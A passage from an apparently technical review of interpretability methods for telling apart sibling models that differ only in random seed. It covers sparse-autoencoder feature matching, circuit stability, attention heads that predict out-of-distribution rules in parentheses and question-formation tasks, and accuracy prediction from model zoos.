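- **Configuration:** they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other correspondences can strengthen the case, but a difference in position alone doesn't refute it.

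Trott tested the idea on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine siblings at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each head's score was its average attention from each token to the one just before it, measured on a set of English stories. In every model, heads with high scores appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens.

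The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some siblings and layer 4 in others, so someone comparing the siblings layer by layer would wrongly conclude that some lacked the head.

The evidence on timing is a little weaker than the average correlation of 0.99 between siblings' growth curves suggests. Any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate well, and even models of different sizes averaged 0.95. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The experiment therefore shows that the heads attend similarly, but not that they meet the minimum standard of shared function.

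### Features from sparse autoencoders

Attention patterns are part of the model itself. Sparse autoencoders instead add a second trained network, with its own seed. If h is the list of activations at one point in a language model, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is a much longer list than h, with one number for each feature, and σ is a function that sets most of these numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping only a few features active at once. Each column of W₂ is a feature's direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers hope individual features will correspond to concepts people can recognise, and usually interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

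The order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so comparing two autoencoders requires matching their features. Paulo and Belrose pair the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the directions the features read (the rows of W₁) and once for the directions they write (the columns of W₂). A feature counts as shared only if both pairings match it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

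They also trained autoencoders with about 33,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, in addition to those for Llama 3 8B. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds shared 42 per cent of their features. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Training for longer increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. An older design that penalises the total activity of the features was more consistent across seeds than the newer one, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

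Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which texts would activate it. Its nearest counterpart in another autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Both autoencoders were trained on the same model, so the difference came entirely from the method. If each had been trained on a different sibling, someone might easily have concluded that only one sibling had learned about such citations.

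To investigate why features fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a close match in the others. Features recurred about 75 per cent of the time on average, but most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also responded more to surface details. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. To compare their importance fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one, which roughly equalised the activity removed. Deleting the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more.

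The unstable features also tended to lie in the same limited region of activation space in every run. Different sets of directions can describe the same region. For example, in three dimensions, a feature that points equally along another autoencoder's three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each. It therefore counts as missing, although the other autoencoder can represent it exactly by combining all three.

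This suggests comparing siblings by the regions that groups of features cover, or by only the features that recur when the autoencoder is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of recurring features by pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable, and it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. However, this filter could remove a feature responsible for a rare failure, since that feature might also be rarely active in ordinary text.

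Several differences could explain the large gap between the 30 per cent overlap in Llama and the 75 per cent recurrence in GPT-2. The experiments used different models, layers and numbers of features, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the writing directions to match. An overlap figure from one experiment therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

### Matched features in rotated coordinates

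Siblings trained from scratch can also represent the same information in rotated coordinates, which is why Theus and colleagues needed rotations to align transformer weights. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that matching features can hide such a rotation. McCann trained autoencoders on nine siblings of Pythia-70M and found that their features seemed to match almost perfectly. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of one sibling's features had a counterpart in another with a cosine above 0.5, and the best cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

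Yet an autoencoder trained on one sibling usually failed on another. McCann measured this by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative in all the deeper ones. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two siblings' activations. This rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

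The rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in a space of this size is 32.00.

This makes the near-perfect match between features puzzling. If siblings had the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, a feature and its true counterpart would point in unrelated directions. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated directions is typically about 0.04, and even the best of several thousand candidates would usually stay below 0.2, so chance alignment can't explain a cosine of 0.9.

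A high overlap between siblings' features may come from the autoencoders' starting weights. If all the autoencoders began with the same random directions and never moved far from them, their features would match regardless of what the siblings had learned. Paulo and Belrose suspected this in an earlier study, which matched features between a model's layers using autoencoders that all started from the same seed. Anyone comparing siblings should therefore give each autoencoder a different seed.

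The recovery in explained variance is also weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. McCann ran the same test on a much smaller transformer trained to track nested brackets. When given random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the autoencoder reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Rotated activations from a sibling scored only slightly better, at 0.98 to 0.99. A good reconstruction therefore mainly shows that two siblings' activations vary along corresponding directions.

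A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both siblings. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two siblings was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Rotation removes part of the apparent difference between siblings, but a lot remains. The rest could come from real differences in what the siblings compute, or from the autoencoder working poorly on activations it was not trained on.

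### Circuits that look different but work alike

The method used to find a circuit may also be unstable. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that a widely used method gave markedly different circuits when they paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences reflect different computations. Their main method, ACDC, starts with every connection between a model's attention heads and its other layers. For each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form the circuit.

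The model had to copy a token. Each prompt contained five random tokens and a sixth, then some distracting tokens, then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. Bayat Makou and colleagues used four bands of tokens, from rare to common, and a mixture with natural frequencies. They extracted 75 circuits, using three fresh samples of prompts for each combination of these five conditions and five sizes of Pythia.

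The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues took connections that appeared in only one condition, added them to a core shared by all the conditions, and compared the gain in accuracy on other conditions with the gain on the original one.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other conditions, as a share of gain on the original |
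|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for rare and common tokens had an overlap of 0.37, but circuits for the same kind of token had an overlap of only 0.39, so the low overlap between rare and common tokens is not strong evidence of two mechanisms. Connections that seemed specific to one frequency band helped nearly as much on the others. In every model except the smallest, when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the internal state for a token from one band with the state for a token from another, the model produced the second token at least 94 per cent of the time.

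Redundancy is a likely cause of these differences. If a model has two routes to the same answer, deleting either one hardly changes the output, so ACDC deletes one and must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can determine which route it keeps.

To check that their method could detect functional differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers that differed only in their seeds on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven siblings learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and disabling the other components in those layers damaged only the memorised answers.

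In those six siblings, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms. The seventh sibling learned both rules but failed the separation check, so it may have divided the work differently, though one model is little evidence.

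When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the method had deleted. In the copying task, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two siblings' circuits could both appear to work under this test because of connections that neither circuit contains.

Rerunning the discovery method can also produce a better circuit. Anani and colleagues repeatedly delete random examples from the dataset, search for a circuit using the rest, and count how often each component appears. They include a component if more than a chosen share τ of the runs include it, exclude it if more than that share exclude it, and otherwise make no decision. If each run deletes examples with probability p, then with high confidence the decisions stay the same after any r changes to the dataset, where r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p,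 rounded down. When p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4.

The resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56 per cent more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. But the guarantee covers only stability. A method that makes the same mistake on every subset of the data will produce a stable circuit that is wrong. If a model has several valid circuits, the method may find one and miss the others.

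Comparing functions is harder across siblings, because a circuit from one can't simply run inside another. McCann tried a version of this comparison on the small bracket model. After aligning siblings that behaved almost identically, McCann disabled ten components one at a time and compared the damage across siblings. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, so a component that is essential in one sibling may matter less in another. With only ten components, these estimates are imprecise. A correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The alignment was also poor, which could explain some of the disagreement.

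### How large a difference has to be

A difference between siblings should count as a warning only if it is larger than the difference between reruns of the method on one sibling. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same sibling share 42 per cent of their features, and autoencoders trained on two different siblings share 38 per cent after alignment. Then 62 per cent of the features don't match between siblings, but 58 per cent don't match even within one sibling. Only the other 4 points are evidence about the siblings, and repeated runs would be needed to show that they aren't due to chance.

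The suspect sibling must also stand out from healthy siblings on the same measurement, in the same layer and with prompts of the same length. In the model that Bali and colleagues studied, a stability of 0.70 was normal in the fifth layer but would have been very unusual in the first.

Identifying a failing run by how unusual it is takes many siblings. If a new sibling is as healthy as the n siblings in the comparison group, it still has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the most unusual of them all. That chance is 20 per cent with four others, as for GPT-2-small, 5 per cent with 19, and 2 per cent with the groups of 50.

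These figures assume a single measurement chosen in advance. GPT-2-small has 144 heads, so testing each at the 5 per cent level would flag about seven heads in a typical healthy sibling. With the same ranking method, keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent would take nearly 2,900 siblings. Choosing a few measurements beforehand, such as the average stability of each layer, is more practical.

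An average baseline can also be misleading if siblings fall into groups. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that studies of a phenomenon across seeds usually treat the details of each seed as noise. They also cite evidence that siblings can form clusters that differ in behaviour and internal mechanisms, like the two among the 100 BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI. A baseline calculated from all 100 would include the distances between the clusters, making a member of the small cluster look less unusual than it is.

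Leaving the bad siblings out of the baseline would solve this, but the validation score can't be used to identify them if it doesn't reflect their failures. The baseline therefore has to come from earlier runs whose OOD behaviour is already known.

A difference that passes all these checks may still be harmless, and a smaller one may be harmful, as in the two-cue model. When a head or feature looks unusual, it is therefore best to disable it, or change the inputs it responds to, and see whether the suspect sibling's answers change in a way that its healthy siblings' answers do not.

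## Predicting a sibling's behaviour from its attention patterns

Healthy siblings differ in many attention patterns, but a pattern can still be informative if it goes with a particular way of solving the task. In their parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues looked for such patterns on ID data and used them to predict how each model would treat OOD strings. This is the most direct test so far of premise 2, that ID data can reveal the difference between siblings. It also bears on premise 4, because a symmetric score such as CKA shows only that two siblings differ, whereas a head that tracks nesting suggests which one checks the nesting.

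### The two rules on short strings

The depth at any symbol is the number of opening parentheses up to and including that symbol, minus the number of closing ones. The counting rule accepts a string if its depth ends at 0. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below 0, because a negative depth means that some closing parenthesis has no matching opening one before it.

| String | Depth at each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of data |
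|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | ID |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | reject | reject | ID |
|) | 1, 0, −1 | reject | reject | ID |
| )((( | −1, 0, 1, 2 | reject | reject | ID |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | OOD |

Each model trained for five passes over 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols. The OOD test has 1,000 strings, all of which the nesting rule rejects. Li and colleagues score a rejection as correct, so a model that checks the nesting perfectly has an OOD accuracy of 100 per cent and one that only counts has 0 per cent. Their decision to treat nesting as the right rule supplies the outside knowledge that premise 4 requires.

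The test contains no string that a model should accept, so a model that rejected anything unfamiliar would score as well as one that had learned to check the nesting.

### Three clusters of models

All 270 models were at least 99 per cent accurate on ID data. Li and colleagues grouped the models by their outputs on the OOD strings and found three clusters. Models in one cluster accept nearly all the strings, as the counting rule does. Models in another reject most of them. The smallest cluster contains 12 one-layer models whose output depends only on the first symbol. They reject any string that begins with a closing parenthesis, which about 55 per cent of the OOD strings do.

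The clusters are less distinct than the researchers suggest when they take them as evidence that models either follow a rule or don't. Of the 270 models, 66 accept every OOD string, 28 reject at least 90 per cent of them (only three reject them all), and 12 are first-symbol models. The other 164 follow no rule closely.

Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns. Two-layer models tend towards the nesting rule, while three-layer models vary widely. Among models with the same settings, changing only the seed for the starting weights or only the seed for the data order moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases, and neither clearly had more influence. These results support premise 1 more strongly than the BERT results do, because all these models were nearly perfect on ID data.

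### A leftover circuit

The 12 first-symbol models can't be using that rule alone on ID data. Every string they should accept begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do about half of those they should reject, so the rule would be only about 75 per cent accurate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives in a leftover, or "vestigial", circuit. They propose that the model relies on this circuit early in training and later learns to suppress it, but only on the kinds of string it trains on. One-layer models that end up counting do often go through a period when they seem to judge OOD strings by the first symbol. All 12 models also trained without weight decay, which tends to shrink a circuit that no longer lowers the loss. No one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up using the first symbol.

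However, the evidence is behavioural, and a single rule would produce the same behaviour. Properly nested strings always begin with an opening parenthesis, so the rule "accept if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis" is correct on all the ID data. The counts are always equal in OOD strings, so the rule's output there depends only on the first symbol. If the models learned this rule, the first-symbol check is part of a working solution rather than a leftover.

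On both accounts, the first-symbol check never changes an answer on in-distribution data, so anyone who disabled it there would wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

### Heads that track depth

A model outputs its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from that marker to every symbol. A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold exactly separates its attention to symbols at negative depth from its attention to all other symbols.

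In the string "())(", only the third symbol has negative depth. A head with attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 tracks depth, because only the third weight exceeds a threshold of 0.5. A head with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 also tracks depth, because it gives more weight to the symbols at non-negative depth. A head with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 does not, because the third weight lies between the others and no threshold separates it from them.

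This test is hard to pass by chance on longer strings. If a string has 20 symbols and half are at negative depth, randomly ordered weights would pass about once in 92,000 attempts. A head is hierarchical if it passes on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths.

Nearly all hierarchical heads are one of two types. A negative-depth detector always attends more to symbols at negative depth. A sign-matching head attends more to symbols whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, counting 0 as non-negative. On the string "())", which ends at −1, both types attend more to the last symbol. On ")(((", which ends at 2, a negative-depth detector attends more to the first symbol and a sign-matching head to the other three. Among models with hierarchical heads on ID data, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had only negative-depth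 detectors and 8 per cent had both.

These descriptions do not always hold on OOD data. Of the heads that were hierarchical on ID strings, 23 per cent were not hierarchical on OOD strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth detectors. A likely reason is that no training string with negative depths ends at exactly 0, so training never determines what a sign-matching head should do in that case. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* similarly reports that simplified versions of a model's representations generally match the original model less well on OOD data. A head's presence can still be informative when its ID description does not fit its behaviour on OOD data.

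### How well the heads predict the rule

In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested their predictors on models they had not used to fit them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The first predictor was the presence of a hierarchical head on in-distribution (ID) data. The second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It learned to predict the rule from five simple statistics of attention on ID strings, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, each summarised across heads. It had no information about depth. The third predictor used only the training settings.

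| Predictor | Random split of the 270 models | Test models share a depth and weight decay not used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone predicted best on the random split, but they can't distinguish siblings.

The last column is close to a true sibling comparison because each test group contains 30 models with the same depth and weight decay. Half have two heads per layer and half have four, but that difference had no significant effect on OOD accuracy. Some of the original 0.85 came from differences between settings, though a fair amount of predictive power remains within each setting.

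An AUROC of 0.73 is high enough to help in choosing a sibling, but too low to show that a particular sibling follows the wrong rule. A yes-or-no marker has this AUROC if, for example, 73 per cent of the nesting models have the head and 27 per cent of the others do. Suppose 10 out of 100 siblings follow the wrong rule. About 7 of those 10 would lack the head, but so would about 24 of the 90 nesting models, so fewer than a quarter of the siblings without the head would follow the wrong rule. Picking a sibling that has the head would lower the risk of getting one that follows the wrong rule from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

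The real errors are probably less symmetrical than those in this example. Li and colleagues found that the head is a reliable sign of nesting, but that models with nearly uniform attention can also reject badly nested strings.

The researchers also compared models within each combination of depth and weight decay. In every combination where the deeper models' OOD accuracy ranged from below to above 50 per cent, the median model without a hierarchical head did no better than the bottom quarter of those with one. The groups are small, though, and the researchers report a statistically significant difference for only one individual combination, three layers with a weight decay of 0.001.

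### Seventy-nine siblings that form questions

The revised paper adds a population of 79 language models that differ essentially only in random seed. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and was trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?"

A model can turn a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). These are the same word in the ID sentences but different words in the OOD sentences, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on the ID validation data.

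Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main auxiliary when the model starts its question. A head qualified if it gave that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80 per cent of the ID sentences. Fifty-nine of the models had such a head, and they followed the hierarchical rule more often than the other 20 (p = 0.007). The result held for a wide range of thresholds.

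The head predicted which models were hierarchical with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the five attention statistics. With 79 models, the margin of error on each figure is about ±0.1. These results agree well with the result for parentheses and are the cleanest evidence for premise 2, because no difference in settings can explain them.

It is less clear why the question-formation head should predict anything. On ID sentences the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that simply finds the first one would also qualify. In the parentheses task, the ID strings do contain negative depths, and a head that tracks depth is visibly doing something that counting doesn't require. The question-formation head shows no such difference on ID data, so its link to the hierarchical rule is an empirical regularity that nobody could have deduced from its attention there.

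### What happens when the heads are disabled

A head can predict which rule a model follows without helping to carry it out. To test whether heads were involved, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means removing a component's influence and measuring what changes. In the parentheses models, they replaced every attention pattern with one that spreads attention equally over all earlier tokens. A transformer can solve a closely related task with uniform attention, so this change would not necessarily harm performance.

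The effect depended on how the heads behaved on OOD strings. Models with negative-depth detectors became less accurate on those strings, as expected if the detectors help check the nesting. Models with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so their attention had been counteracting the rule that those heads predict. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, and using each head's average pattern instead of uniform attention gave the same result.

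This finding needs a qualification for forecasting, where only ID data is available. When the researchers classified heads by their ID behaviour, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. The sign-matching heads that become negative-depth detectors on OOD strings may explain part of the difference. The heads a forecaster can identify thus mostly seem to support the nesting rule, and finding the group that suppresses it would require running the OOD test.

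Sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers like the proposed first-symbol circuit. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a component that malfunctions when the data change.

In the question-formation models, the heads seemed to do nothing. Ablating them in the 59 models that had them changed OOD accuracy by an average of +0.2 or −0.7 percentage points, depending on the method. Both changes were within the range expected by chance, and ID accuracy stayed perfect.

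The effect of ablation on ID accuracy can also be a poor guide to its effect on OOD accuracy. In the parentheses models, ablation lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5 points on average but had large effects on OOD accuracy. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits replace the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

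If disabling an unusual component changes a sibling's answers, the component therefore matters. But a component that has no effect on in-distribution data may still determine what the sibling does on unfamiliar kinds of input, so a useful ablation needs to include them.

### Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

Many interpretability researchers judge an explanation mainly by whether it is causally faithful, meaning that it describes components the model uses to produce its behaviour. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop version of the parentheses study, challenged the view that causal intervention is the only basis for explaining behaviour.

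Li and colleagues compare their method to twin studies in genetics. Researchers learn a lot from correlations across many pairs of twins, while editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes and make the result hard to interpret. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view that theories exist to predict observations. On this view, "this model represents depth" is a good description if it predicts what the model will do, whether or not the model uses the attention head being studied to produce its answer.

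*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case. It separates three questions that require increasingly strong evidence. If some activations predict when a language model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from those activations. If changing the activations also changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular request it granted, or that the activations are the only mechanism of refusal.

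Li and colleagues could accept all of this, because they never claim that a head which predicts nesting must cause it. The disagreement is about when we can trust a correlation to hold. If weight decay promoted both hierarchical heads and the nesting rule, the two would occur together across the 270 models even if they were unrelated among siblings. The test on new settings largely answers that objection, but it can't show that the correlation will hold for a new task or optimiser. Unless we know why the head accompanies the rule, we will find it hard to predict which changes would break the correlation.

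The two-cue model illustrates the risk if we add a third neuron that has no effect on the model's output. Training might happen to make this neuron copy colour in every sibling that relies on colour and copy shape in the others. The neuron would then predict each sibling's behaviour perfectly, although deleting it would change nothing. If a new training recipe made the neuron copy colour in every sibling, the forecast would, without warning, be wrong for any sibling that relied on shape.

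In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, a standard both sides could accept. They treat successful prediction as the strongest form of evaluation, and they rate attention as failing all three criteria. The forecasts on held-out models are evidence against the failing rating on prediction, at least for small transformers. The other two ratings are harder to dispute because a quarter of sign-matching heads change type between in-distribution and out-of-distribution strings.

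### Causal features as predictors within one model

The best evidence for causal features comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted which of its individual answers would be wrong.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known algorithm for the task. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm checks the price against each bound and answers yes if it passes both checks. The method then has three steps:

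1. On ID prompts, find the part of the model's internal state that carries the result of each check. Copying that part from one prompt to another should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.
2. For a new prompt, copy the same part of its internal state into several ID prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Record how often the model then gives the answer that the copied value implies. If it usually does, predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

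The idea is that an answer is more likely to be right if it came from the computation that produced the model's earlier correct answers. Huang and colleagues compared this method with using the model's confidence in its answer and with ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers that predict correctness from activations chosen without causal analysis. The table gives the AUROC for four of the ten OOD tests, using the best version of each of the other methods.

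| Task and change to the prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out which person received something, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |

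Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten tests. But it differs from a probe in more than its use of causal features, so the table does not show how much those features helped. Changing only the probe's position gives a cleaner comparison. Moving it from the prompt's last token to the causal features raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.22 in six tests and made almost no difference in the other four, probably because the causal features were already at the last token.

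Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that had a strong causal effect on the model's answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

The two studies make different comparisons, which is why their conclusion that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour seems to contradict the results for question formation. Huang and colleagues ask whether one model's usual computation worked on a particular input, so the components of that computation are the natural place to look. Li and colleagues ask which of many models learned a rule. Researchers can't distinguish siblings by a component that all of them use, even if it is essential to each one, but they can distinguish them by a by-product of learning the rule.

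Counterfactual simulation also needs the OOD inputs, though not their correct answers, so its success is not evidence for premise 2. A developer might run it on every sibling and choose the one predicted to answer the most inputs correctly. Huang and colleagues did not test this use, which would also require knowing the right algorithm in advance.

### Comparing whole circuits

Others have tried to use causal structure to rank entire models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* that CKA and SVCCA provably cannot detect rerouting, because two models can produce the same activations through different circuits. Such measures can miss an important difference, as CKA did for the two-cue siblings, where it was exactly 1. But the proof concerns models whose activations are identical according to the measure. Siblings' activations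 usually differ, and CKA did separate the best BERTs from the worst, so it does not always miss rerouting.

Their alternative extracts a circuit for each class of picture in each visual style, such as photographs or sketches. It then rates the similarity of circuits from different styles from 0 to 1. A model's score is the average similarity for the same class minus the average for different classes. If two classes have same-class similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

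Across 48 image models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for CKA and 0.23 for SVCCA. The 48 models include one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation, so none of them are siblings. This matters because, in the parentheses experiment, predicting from the training settings alone reached an AUROC of 0.95 but fell to nearly chance when the test models shared a new setting. Banerjee and colleagues expect the gaps between scores to be larger across training methods than within one. They also prove that the score recovers the true ranking given enough visual styles, but the proof assumes that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher expected score.

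### From known rules to unknown failures

Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they looked inside any model, so they knew to look for attention to depth. Few developers have that knowledge. The random forest didn't need it, but it had to be trained on models whose OOD behaviour was already known, 150 of them in the random split. Training that many siblings takes little compute for small transformers but is infeasible for a large language model.

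Premise 5 does not hold in these experiments, because running a small transformer on the 1,000 OOD strings takes very little computing. It could hold if each OOD test were expensive, for example because experts had to judge the outputs, and if earlier siblings had already been tested.

Model size is another obstacle, because the models had only one to six layers and Li and colleagues warn that single attention heads may matter less in larger ones. Image classifiers need different markers, such as the geometric measures in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026).

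Results from current language models are discouraging so far. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. That task concerns one model rather than a family of siblings, but forecasts from siblings' internals also need to be compared with forecasts made without them. For siblings with perfect ID accuracy, an obvious baseline would be their confidence on ID strings.

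Hierarchical heads might still help someone choose inputs for direct testing, and Lee and colleagues also propose using internal findings this way. A developer who had never thought about nesting might notice that some siblings have heads that respond to negative depth and others don't. The developer could then write a string with negative depth and equal counts, such as "())(", and see which siblings accept it.

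## Failure markers found in large sets of trained models

Someone who doesn't know which rules a model might have learned can instead collect many trained models, measure how each behaves on OOD data, and search for a number, computed from a model's internals, that correlates with bad behaviour. Researchers call this number a marker and use it to predict failure. A large collection of trained models with recorded settings and results is called a model zoo.

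Markers could help with premise 4, which requires a way to tell which of two siblings is bad. Earlier models show whether high or low values of a marker go with failure, so a marker can suggest which sibling to distrust, while a symmetric score such as CKA cannot. But most model zoos contain models with different architectures or settings, and their patterns may not hold among siblings.

### Predicting accuracy from weights

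In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers with the same 4,970-weight architecture. For each of four image datasets, they drew 30,000 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the weight decay strength and the fraction of training images to use. They trained one network with each combination and recorded its test accuracy.

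They then fitted a predictor in three steps:

1. Summarise each network as a short list of numbers. The most successful list had 56 entries: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and quartiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same for the biases (constants that each neuron adds to its input).
2. Use half of the networks to fit a function from these numbers to test accuracy, making the average squared error as small as possible.
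3. Test the function on the other half.

The predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average accuracy. For networks trained on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, a predictor made of many small decision trees reached 0.984, while a simpler, essentially linear predictor given the same 56 numbers reached 0.727. The predictors could also rank networks trained on datasets that were new to the predictors.

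This impressive result doesn't address hidden failures, because the predictors estimated ID accuracy, which a developer can measure directly. Many of the networks had also failed visibly. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10 per cent, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes. Part of the predictors' success must therefore come from distinguishing networks that had learned something from those that had learned nothing.

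The zoo also contains no siblings, because Unterthiner and colleagues used only one seed per combination of settings to avoid leakage. If one sibling is used for fitting and another for testing, a predictor can identify the settings they share and repeat the first sibling's result. Unterthiner and colleagues suspected this had happened in an earlier study with three seeds per combination. In that study's models, the gap between training and test accuracy had a variance of about 10⁻⁵ among siblings and 10⁻³ among all networks.

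Those variances show that a predictor can have a high R² without distinguishing siblings. If the seed accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, a predictor that outputs only the average result for each combination of settings has an R² of about 0.99, yet it gives every sibling in a family the same forecast. A zoo for diagnosing siblings would need many seeds per combination and a separate check of how well the marker ranks the models within each family.

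### Measuring the shape of a class

Doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease well before they understood how the body processes fats. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* proposes that AI researchers similarly look for markers that predict failure, even when they can't yet explain the mechanism.

Its markers describe the activations in the layer just before an image classifier's final decision. Each picture gives a point with one coordinate per neuron, and the pictures of one class form a cloud of points. A simple way to count the directions in which a cloud varies is the participation ratio:

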